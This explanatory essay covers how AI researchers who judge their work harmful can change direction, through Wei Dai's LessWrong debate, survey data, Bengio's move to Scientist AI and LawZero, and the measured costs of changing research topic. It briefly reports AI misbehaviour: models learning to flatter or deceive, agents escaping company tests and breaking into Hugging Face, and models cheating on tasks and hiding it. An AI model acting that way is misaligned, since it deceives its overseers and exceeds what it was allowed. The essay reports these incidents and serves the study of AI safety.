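# How AI researchers who think their work does harm can change direction within the field

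## Staying in AI research after concluding that one's work does harm

Some AI researchers have come to believe that their work adds to a serious danger. They worry that criminals or armies could misuse AI systems, that the systems could fail where lives depend on them, or that systems more capable than people could one day pursue goals nobody intended, possibly causing human extinction. A few researchers resign over this. Others stay because research is what they know how to do, they need the income, or they expect to do more good inside the field than outside it. Those who stay have to work out what they can do about their belief and whether any of it can change which work their colleagues consider important.

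Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research mainly aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. The two differ in aim, but a single paper can both make AI systems more capable and help prevent harm.

### A question under a LessWrong post

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, posted *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* on LessWrong, an internet forum for discussing reasoning and the long-term dangers of AI. He objected to the phrase "AI risk" because it may lead researchers to think of something like an accident in a physics laboratory, and to carry on because their own project has almost no chance of destroying the world. He argued that people have to work out how to build, or become, a superintelligence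 that shares human values, which seems very difficult. In his view, any progress that brings forward the date by which they need the answer, without contributing to it, is therefore bad, however harmless the project looks on its own.

One commenter asked what the typical AI researcher would do if the argument succeeded. The commenter thought it absurd to expect such a person to quit and take up the foundations of value. The researcher might change topics within AI, but it is hard to tell in advance which topics will advance capabilities. Worse, the field rewards capability demonstrations, meaning published results or products valued because a system does something no system did before. Researchers who avoid work that leads to such results end up in less prestigious jobs, where they have less influence over the best students of the next generation. If this is right, their sacrifice is partly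 self-defeating, because the people who care most about the danger give up the jobs in which they could have shaped the field.

Wei Dai answered that people worried about AI could persuade researchers to lend credibility to the argument, steer promising young people into other careers, take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers, or hire the best converts to continue in secret. The commenter found these ideas interesting but replied that they missed the problem, which was how to leave a "line of retreat" for researchers who come to believe that their work contributes to harm. This would be a way to act on the new belief that uses their existing skills and does not end their careers. The commenter had the impression that many more young researchers now took the arguments seriously, but thought it unclear how this should affect what they did, apart from spreading the arguments or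 changing career. In the commenter's view, averting the danger would take a gradual shift in what the AI community considers important work, and the most viable way to achieve that was to give individuals a way to express their changed beliefs in their work. Wei Dai conceded that he had misread the first comment, and called the problem hard but worth thinking about.

In that reply, the commenter claimed that the field needs to change its view of what is important, and that individual researchers can bring this about by voicing their beliefs in their own work. The commenter offered no evidence for the second claim, which is the more doubtful of the two because the rewards that make a dissenting researcher's position awkward also make it easy for colleagues to ignore what that researcher writes.

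Asked whether he would risk anything for his belief or only talk about it, Wei Dai said that he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory, his own theory of rational choice, and had argued against others publishing such papers, although he would have liked to see his name in print. He expected this to slow AI progress somewhat, not to stop it. The same questioner had asked whether "AI progress" begins with statistics, theory, speech recognition or self-driving cars. Wei Dai admitted that he saw no natural boundary and that the argument extends to computer hardware, so anyone criticized for their research can point to someone in a neighbouring field whose work is just as dangerous. A researcher who accepts the argument may therefore still struggle to find a harmless topic.

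### The project, the employer and the field

Researchers who think their work does harm may be making one of three judgements, which call for different responses. They may object to a particular project, such as a face-recognition system for a police force with a record of abuse, but see nothing wrong with computer vision in general. They can then solve the problem by changing projects, without leaving their employer. Or they may think their project is harmless in itself but helps a harmful employer, as improving a reckless company's billing software would. Changing projects within the company then does little, and the choice is between pressing the company to behave differently and working somewhere else. The third judgement, which Wei Dai makes, is that the field as a whole is moving in a dangerous direction. Researchers who share it might respond by working on something that contributes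 to the solution or by trying to change the field's direction, but moving to another employer in the same line of business wouldn't address their concern.

A researcher can think that the field is dangerous and still think that their own project makes it safer. In 2026 the non-profit organisation Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of the frontier companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report on the series by SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than ten per cent, which he called absurdly high. He stays because he believes that his own work directly reduces the danger, and says he would leave if he did not. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic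 because he thought that AI development needs real government oversight, and changing projects within the company could not have provided that. The interviewees are not a representative sample, because Palisade found them through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. Researchers who conclude that they should keep a well-paid job may also be swayed by the pay. Mary Phuong, another interviewee from Google DeepMind, raised this worry herself, telling viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

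Many researchers reject the third judgement and hold that capabilities work does more good than harm. Better systems may speed up medicine and science, in which case delaying them would also harm people. A reader of Wei Dai's post did not see how anyone could solve a problem about which people know virtually nothing. Nobody could have designed provably secure online banking before the internet existed, and it may likewise take real progress towards dangerous AI before anyone can make it safe. Surveys have found many optimists among researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey of machine learning researchers that found significant optimism about how human-level machine intelligence would affect society. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii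 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected a very good or fairly good long-run effect on humanity and 29.1 per cent a bad one, though almost 40 per cent wanted work on the most advanced systems to slow down. The poll is too small to carry much weight, but it does not suggest that the optimists have disappeared.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about what safety researchers lack. If they lack strong systems to study, someone who builds stronger systems is helping to solve the problem, but if they mainly lack time, that person is leaving them less of it. Researchers have to act without an agreed answer, and the answer may differ from one kind of capabilities work to another.

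### Exit, voice and what lies between

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished two responses. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and arguing for change, by complaint, petition or protest. Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave can make managers listen. But where exit is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the critics who would have pressed hardest for improvement. Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that discourages people from leaving and so gives voice a chance to work.

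This scheme fits a research field imperfectly. A field has no management to complain to, so researchers have to voice their objections to colleagues through papers, talks, peer reviews and conversation. A researcher can also make a partial exit, leaving a line of work while keeping their job and staying in the field. Colleagues who see the change of topic can't know that the reason was moral unless the researcher tells them.

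The main options are as follows.

| Option | What the researcher does | Judgement it answers | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another topic | Takes up questions less likely to speed dangerous systems | The project is harmful | Lost time and a weaker claim to expertise |
| Another application | Brings the same methods to a use with less potential for harm | The project is harmful | New subject knowledge and new collaborators |
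| Safety research | Works on preventing serious harm | The project or the field is harmful | Retraining, and results that may also raise capability |
| Refusing particular tasks | Declines a contract, a feature or a publication | The project is harmful | Friction with superiors, lost credit |
| Voice within papers | States the changed view in technical or argumentative papers | The field is harmful | Space, effort and possibly reviewers' goodwill |
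| Voice at work | Objects to managers, alone or with colleagues | The employer is harmful | Standing, promotion, sometimes the job |
| Leaving | Resigns from the employer or abandons the field | The employer or the field is harmful | Income, access and influence from within |

Some of these costs are measurable. The pivot penalty, for example, is the drop in the impact of a researcher's new work as it moves further from their earlier topics. The benefits are harder to establish. Refusing a task prevents little if a colleague finishes it the following week, which is known as the problem of replaceability. Researchers can also voice concerns in their papers, through a sentence in the discussion section, an impact statement (which covers the work's possible good and bad effects on society), or a position paper (which argues for a view about what the field should do).

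Researchers can also combine exit and voice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and said publicly that he did so because the builders of AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that many of his colleagues and other researchers have since aired similar views. It is unclear whether they spoke because he did, since a good deal of alarming news about AI agents had already come out that summer.

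Which options in the table are open to a person depends on circumstances that have little to do with the merits of the argument. Ines, an invented example, is in the third year of a doctorate in a country where she is not a citizen. She works on making it cheaper to train language models, which are systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and she has two papers on the subject. She comes to accept an argument like Wei Dai's, and now thinks cheaper training mostly lets more companies build stronger models sooner.

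Her supervisor's grant pays her stipend, and the grant proposal promises cheaper training. Her visa depends on her enrolment, so leaving the programme means leaving the country. Her first job depends on letters of recommendation from her supervisor, who knows a lot about training costs but not much about safety research. If she changes subject completely, she may need a year to produce a first paper, and she has about eighteen months of funding left. Until then, every employer who looks at her two papers will see a specialist in the work she has come to distrust. She has been sending money home, and a frontier company has offered her a summer internship at several times her stipend.

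Ines could spend her last thesis chapter on whether models trained by her cheap method are worse at refusing dangerous requests. This would use her skills, and her grant might well cover it. She could say in her next paper what she thinks cheaper training leads to, if her co-authors agree. She could also turn down the internship. All of these options fit within her visa and funding, but it is hard to argue that they would undo the effect of the papers she has already published. A tenured professor has far more freedom to change direction. A senior engineer at a company may have savings, which Ines does not, but also colleagues and unvested shares to lose. Advice that ignores these differences tends to offer little more than encouragement to be brave.

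### How many researchers are worried

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2022) report the best-known older figure in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 answered. Of these, 68 per cent said AI safety should have a higher priority than it did at the time, up from 49 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Part of the rise may be due to a change in how the survey defined AI safety. The updated definition was broad and included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends, so researchers could want more of this work without thinking their own was harmful.

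The current counterpart is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. The fourth round collected answers in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 72 per cent of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. The median answer to a general question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was a 10 per cent chance, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Yet there was no majority for slowing down. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" grew from 5 to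 9 per cent.

These numbers may not represent the field. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about a tenth of the people it wrote to, and kept 1,580 respondents for analysis. Staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Some AI researchers also criticise the survey series severely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that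 at least one survey should find out whether researchers hold this worry. The low response rate is a problem for all the results, but these criticisms weaken the extinction estimates more than the 72 per cent figure, which does not depend on imagining any particular catastrophe.

A differently worded question got different answers. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, without giving them a list of answers to choose from. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent the control or alignment of AI systems, while malicious use was the most common answer at about 11 per cent. These shares are approximate, because Karanam did most of the sorting by hand and the categories overlap. The result is still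 compatible with that of AI Impacts, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten when asked but worry more about forged videos from day to day. Researchers who doubt their own work will therefore often be thinking of misuse, and switching to another application or refusing a task may be enough to address that concern. None of these figures shows how many researchers think their own work does harm. The 72 per cent indicates at most how many might listen sympathetically to a colleague who said so.

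### From belief to action

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons how they would respond if their own organisation decided to conduct it. Three quarters said they would avoid the work themselves, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing. As a share of all respondents, 31 per cent would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent would speak out to the media or online. But the decision was hypothetical, and it concerned a clearly defined project whose moral character was obvious. A researcher who worries about the general advance of capabilities faces no such moment of decision and can always put off acting.

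Evidence on what people actually did is much more limited. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who wanted to learn how to interest more researchers in safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented two arguments, first that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous, and second that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The researchers said whether they found each argument valid and whether they would work on AI alignment, the part of safety research aimed at making systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Five to six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them with two yes-or-no questions: had the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and had it caused them to take any new actions in their work?

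Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the researchers interviewed replied. Of these, 51 per cent (roughly forty people) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent (roughly a dozen) reported new actions. A lasting effect on beliefs need not be the belief that one's work does harm, and "new actions" could mean anything from changing research programme to reading a paper, so these figures don't show that most of those persuaded did nothing about it. There was also no comparison group, and people may give a generous answer to someone who has spent an hour talking with them. Still, a dozen changes of some kind is a respectable result for so short a conversation. None of the dozen had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which suggests that researchers' declared interest is a poor guide to what they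 later do.

When asked about starting alignment research, the interviewees wanted to know which directions were close to their current interests and skills. Gates suspects that many of them took the question to be whether they had enough flexibility to take on such a project, and whether there was one related to what they already did. Gates concluded that anyone presenting the arguments should bring concrete problems close to the listener's own research, because general philosophical ideas give people nothing they can use in their work. The researchers were themselves asking for the line of retreat discussed on LessWrong ten years earlier.

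The interviews also bear on the commenter's fear that dissenters will end up in minor posts. In Gates's sample, researchers who sympathized with both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.37, among 67 people). Those who found the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a person has published and how often others cite it. Gates did not correct for the many comparisons in the analysis, so the pattern may be partly chance. If it holds, researchers can sympathize with the arguments and still hold prestigious posts. But the commenter was talking about researchers who had given up the work that wins such posts, which sympathy alone does not require.

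## Yoshua Bengio changes his research programme, 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio is probably the best-known researcher to have redirected his work because he came to think it dangerous. He is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, underlies nearly all current AI. In August 2023 he described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website.

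### From Russell's book to GPT-4

For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio wanted to find out whether a few simple principles could explain intelligence. His results seemed so far from human abilities that he didn't think about their misuse. Once industry took up deep learning, he paid more attention to its social effects, worked on uses in drug discovery and climate change, and joined efforts to write ethical guidelines for AI. He did this alongside his work on making neural networks more capable.

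He also read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of highly capable machines whose objectives differ from human intentions. Bengio understood the argument and thought it deserved attention, but he did not change his research. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then. He also thought human-level systems would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so it seemed too early to design safety mechanisms for them. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks what he calls "system 2" abilities. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised this term for slow, deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the fast, intuitive judgement of "system 1".

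All of these reasons for carrying on assumed that human-level AI was far off. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its underlying design was probably much the same, with more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a training method that he hoped would supply the deliberate reasoning these models still lacked. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He added, following Hinton, that human-level machines would soon become superhuman, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second.

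If his own programme succeeded, it would now bring the dangerous systems closer. His reading on safety had meanwhile convinced him that nobody knew how to make an AI agent (a system that pursues goals by acting) controllable. In March 2023 he spoke out publicly. He was also the lead signatory of an open letter, which Patriquin (2026) describes in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The letter asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but they did not.

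Bengio knew the argument for about four years but changed direction only when ChatGPT made the danger seem near, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change colleagues' minds through argument. Russell's book may still have prepared him. Bengio says it made him more aware of the risk, but one person's recollection can't show whether he would have reacted differently to ChatGPT without it.

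### Why researchers resist the conclusion

In the essay, Bengio attributes the delay partly to how the conclusion would have affected his view of himself and his work. Most people want to think of themselves as good and their work as useful, and this gives them the energy to continue. A researcher who accepts that the work may be destructive has to question an identity built over decades, and it is easier to push the thought aside or believe a reassuring argument. In September 2023 he told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

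Bengio judged himself more harshly in an October 2026 letter to the researchers he had trained, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He says he fell into motivated reasoning and, to keep doing work he loved, told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time.

But a researcher in 2019 who sincerely expected human-level AI to take a century had a decent reason not to change topic, even if that estimate also protected their self-image. We can't tell from Bengio's testimony how much the estimate influenced him and how much self-image did, and hindsight may have led him to give self-image too much weight. A researcher whose reasons for carrying on all depend on one estimate can decide in advance what evidence would change it.

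Bengio also admits that cognitive biases probably still affect his own thinking, and asks people on both sides to examine the motives behind their certainty. He proposes keeping every view that fits the facts and giving each some weight. His example is a 1939 disagreement between two nuclear physicists. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that people making decisions must guard against unproven dangers. Since writing this, he has started helping to run an organisation that raises money by pointing to the danger of AI, so a self-serving bias could now push him towards overstating it.

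### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio moved into technical safety research in stages. He told TIME in 2023 that he intended to make the move, and that December he gave a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, on how one might quantify an AI system's safety. In spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, proposed a system called Scientist AI. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for that system's safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

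The proposal is based on concerns about how companies train language models. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or deceive. In both cases the model may end up pursuing goals that nobody chose. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by estimating how probable statements are, without trying to make anything happen.

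Its core is a neural network, the Predictor, whose output *Q*(*y* | *x*) is an estimate of the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from prior beliefs and updating them on all the data. Bengio uses "honesty" to mean answering with this probability. An honest answer can be wrong if the data are poor, but the Predictor does not adjust it to achieve an effect.

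Unlike in usual training, software first rewrites most of the training text as records of who said what. If a blogger writes that a vaccine causes baldness, the data records that the blogger wrote it, and the Predictor must infer how likely the claim is to be true. The claim may be true, or the blogger may sell a rival product. The Predictor learns to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, instead of continuing their text as they would.

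The other difference is that developers never select or adjust the Predictor according to what happens when people act on its answers. If they scored it on whether its published forecasts of bank runs came true, training could favour a Predictor that causes the events it forecasts, since a forecast can start a run. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed set of data, and call the property consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still predict the consequences of releasing an answer, and a separate program, the guardrail, uses those predictions. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

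Much of the design comes from Bengio's earlier programme. The Predictor can answer immediately, as in system 1. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, somewhat like the steps of a proof sketch, which the Predictor evaluates and averages over before answering. This second method provides the deliberate reasoning Bengio had long wanted to give neural networks.

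The idea of training a network to approximate Bayesian answers also predates his change of mind. Computing a posterior exactly is usually impossible because it requires summing over an enormous number of hypotheses. Bengio's group had developed GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate objects with a probability proportional to a given reward. If the objects are hypotheses, and the reward for each is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, the network generates hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability without computing the sum. The group had used such methods to propose experiments and causal models in science. In a November 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he described his move to safety as a big pivot. His aim changed much more than his methods did, which probably kept the pivot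 penalty down.

### What the safety argument needs

Even if the ideal answers are safe, a real training run produces an imperfect Predictor, and the danger is that it might be one whose errors let serious harm past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers lie from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

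probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because great harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users seriously, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They call the figure illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. But the figure is so small because it assumes independence, which could easily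 fail. One flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate slow psychological damage, might produce all 10,000 errors. They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental.

The argument also assumes that nobody has arranged the prior beliefs or data to steer the system towards harm. Even with an ideal Predictor, the guardrail would have to be safe enough over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to something dangerous. Nobody can directly compute *C* or *R*. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The software that rewrites the training text exists in the paper only as a list of requirements. The argument doesn't cover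 misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

LawZero (2026) said when announcing the paper that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim goes beyond the mathematics, because the accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. A company would want to know how well the system performs on a given budget. If it needs far more computing power than an ordinary model of similar ability, competing companies will still face a trade-off.

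### LawZero's record so far

LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant later helped bring total funding above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. By July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff, by Patriquin's count, and its co-president, Sam Ramadori, hoped to have 100 within a year.

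In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million for LawZero, according to the organisation. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The sum is large for a safety organisation little more than a year old. The announcement came while news outlets were reporting on AI agents escaping from company tests.

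The technical results are much more limited. The July paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates whether another company's AI system is about to do harm and, if so, blocks the action. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals because he expects trouble sooner than he did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawZero wants to show soon that developers can train AI systems without encouraging them to cheat on their tasks and hide it.

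The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* welcomes the 2025 proposal's short-term plan, which is to train a language model to anticipate what might go wrong with a user's request, but judges the full plan unworkable. If that is right, LawZero may still produce a useful monitor, but that would be less than Bengio set out to build.

### Is a safe and capable system still capabilities work?

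Scientist AI counts as safety research, but it could still make AI more capable. Yoshua Bengio's website describes LawZero's goal as a machine both highly capable and safe by design, and LawZero expects the system to speed up research in medicine, cybersecurity and other fields. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent. A summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, adds that he thinks such a system could reason better than current models. One of LawZero's vice-presidents told Patriquin that it might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT. A sceptic could fairly say that Bengio feels better about his work but is still trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, now with public money.

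Bengio answered this when the government funding was announced, saying that safety is itself a core capability and that scientific innovation and public safety must advance together. In an earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he argued that economic and military pressure will drive capabilities forward whether or not anyone knows how to make them safe. On this view, LawZero speeds up progress only a little but makes a good outcome considerably more likely. His 2026 paper adds a technical argument that the training conditions that make the Predictor accurate also make sustained deception unlikely.

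The technical reply is the strongest, but it applies only to a Predictor that developers train as the paper prescribes and place behind a guardrail. Bengio told CBS News that models can leak and that others can copy methods. If the Explainer turned out to be a much better way of reasoning, a company could adopt it, drop consequence-invariance and train an ordinary agent. The appeal to outside pressure is a claim about replaceability, which many people who build frontier models also use to justify their work. It is more persuasive from Bengio because he is working on a problem that the companies have not solved, whereas another frontier company would mostly duplicate what exists.

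Wei Dai objected to progress that brings the danger closer without helping to solve it, and that objection doesn't apply to Scientist AI if it works. Whether it does more good than harm would then depend on how much of it is useful without the safety conditions, which nobody can measure until LawZero has a working system. Other safety methods have raised capability, so it is reasonable to worry that this one may too. LawZero could reduce that risk by withholding results that improve reasoning but contribute little to safety.

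### Position, colleagues and Hinton's different choice

Few researchers could repeat what Bengio did. He had been a professor for more than three decades when he changed course, and he kept his chair. He had no industry salary to give up. He is the most cited computer scientist in the world, which must have helped him raise US$30 million for a system that did not exist. The difficulties he describes are mainly emotional. A doctoral student such as Ines would face different ones and could not found an institute. She could still reuse old methods for a new purpose and start with a talk and some papers, as he did before building an organisation.

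Some evidence suggests that others around Bengio moved too. Mila incubated LawZero and houses it, and BetaKit reports that many LawZero researchers have connections to Mila. The July 2026 paper has sixteen authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Three of those ten, including Bengio, also list Mila, and another lists McGill University, also in Montreal. This shows that Bengio has drawn colleagues into safety research, although some may have studied safety already, since affiliations don't show what people worked on before. They also don't show that he persuaded anyone, because a well-funded employer attracts people for ordinary reasons. The jobs are still useful, because researchers who already had doubts but no job to go to now have about forty positions, and perhaps soon a hundred, where they can act on those doubts.

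In October 2026 Bengio wrote to the people he had trained, which suggests that many of them had not followed him. He accepts that staff of frontier companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough and that those who put safety first should leave. Neel Nanda, who has stayed at Google DeepMind, would presumably disagree. Bengio has never had to decide whether to leave a frontier company himself, and since he says that LawZero needs people, his advice is also a recruitment appeal.

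Geoffrey Hinton reached much the same conclusion at about the same time and, according to Bengio, independently. Hinton worked for Google and left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had acted responsibly, so he was not leaving in protest. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to gain a voice. Bengio could already speak freely as a professor, so he could keep his post and change his research instead. Hinton has since had influence mainly as a public advocate, which requires a reputation but no new research programme.

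In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter from scientists calling for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, did not sign, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight body*. He attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures and sees no existential risk in them. Bengio's standing helped him reach the UN Security Council, where he spoke about these incidents in September 2026, but it has not brought even the three prizewinners into agreement.

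## Measured costs of changing research topic

Few researchers have Yoshua Bengio's standing, so his case is a poor guide to what a change of topic usually costs. Two studies of scientists in general are more useful. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the impact of papers close to their authors' earlier work with that of papers far from it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to move a biomedical scientist to a slightly different topic. Neither study looks separately at people who moved for moral reasons, but they too have to learn a new subject and find new readers.

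### How far a researcher has moved

Hill and colleagues measure a change of topic by the journals a researcher cites. They count how many references in a new paper go to each journal, make the same count for the papers its author published in the previous three years, and compare the two patterns. If *a*<sub>j</sub> is the number of references to journal *j* in the earlier papers and *b*<sub>j</sub> the number in the new one, then

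pivot size = 1 − Σ *a*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub> / (√Σ *a*<sub>j</sub>² × √Σ *b*<sub>j</sub>²).

The fraction is called the cosine similarity. It equals 1 if the old and new papers cite journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they cite no journals in common. Pivot size therefore runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

Ines, the invented doctoral student, has doubts about her work on cheaper training. She could use the formula to compare a possible thesis chapter, on how well cheaply trained models refuse dangerous requests, with a policy paper on regulating AI chips. Suppose the references are as follows.

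| Venue | Her earlier papers | Chapter on refusals | Paper on chip regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| ICML | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| A computer systems journal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A policy journal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A law journal | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The squares in each column add up to 49, so each square root is 7. For the chapter, the products with her earlier papers are 18, 18 and 4, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 40/49, or 0.82, and the pivot size is 0.18. The policy paper shares only NeurIPS with her earlier work, so its similarity is 12/49 and its pivot size is 0.76.

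Hill and colleagues describe three real researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020. A virologist who had studied viruses in bats and camels, including a related coronavirus, had a pivot size of 0.18. Another, who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, had 0.51. The third, who had mostly written about the mathematics of urban crime before forecasting the epidemic, had 0.95. This researcher probably reused much of that mathematics, but epidemiologists cite different journals from criminologists. Pivot size measures the distance between bodies of literature, so people whose skills transfer well can still have a large one. An engineer who moves from using computer vision for face recognition to using it for crop disease would have a pivot size like that of someone learning a new field.

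### What large pivots cost

Hill and colleagues' main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They count a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. They call this difference the pivot penalty.

Hill and colleagues report that the penalty also applies to average citations. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged about 30 per cent more citations than the mean for their field and year, and those with the largest about 55 per cent fewer. The relationship was negative in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields they examined, and in most fields it grew steeper over time. It also appeared in patents. When researchers moved into a new broad field, such as from chemistry to economics, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to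 0.7, and their chance of a hit fell by roughly 40 per cent.

These figures cover only published work. To include unpublished work, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 (papers posted online before or without formal publication). Virtually all the preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, while those with the largest pivots were about 35 per cent less likely to do so. Reducing the 2.2 per cent hit rate by the same proportion gives about 1.4 per cent, though the two samples cover different years.

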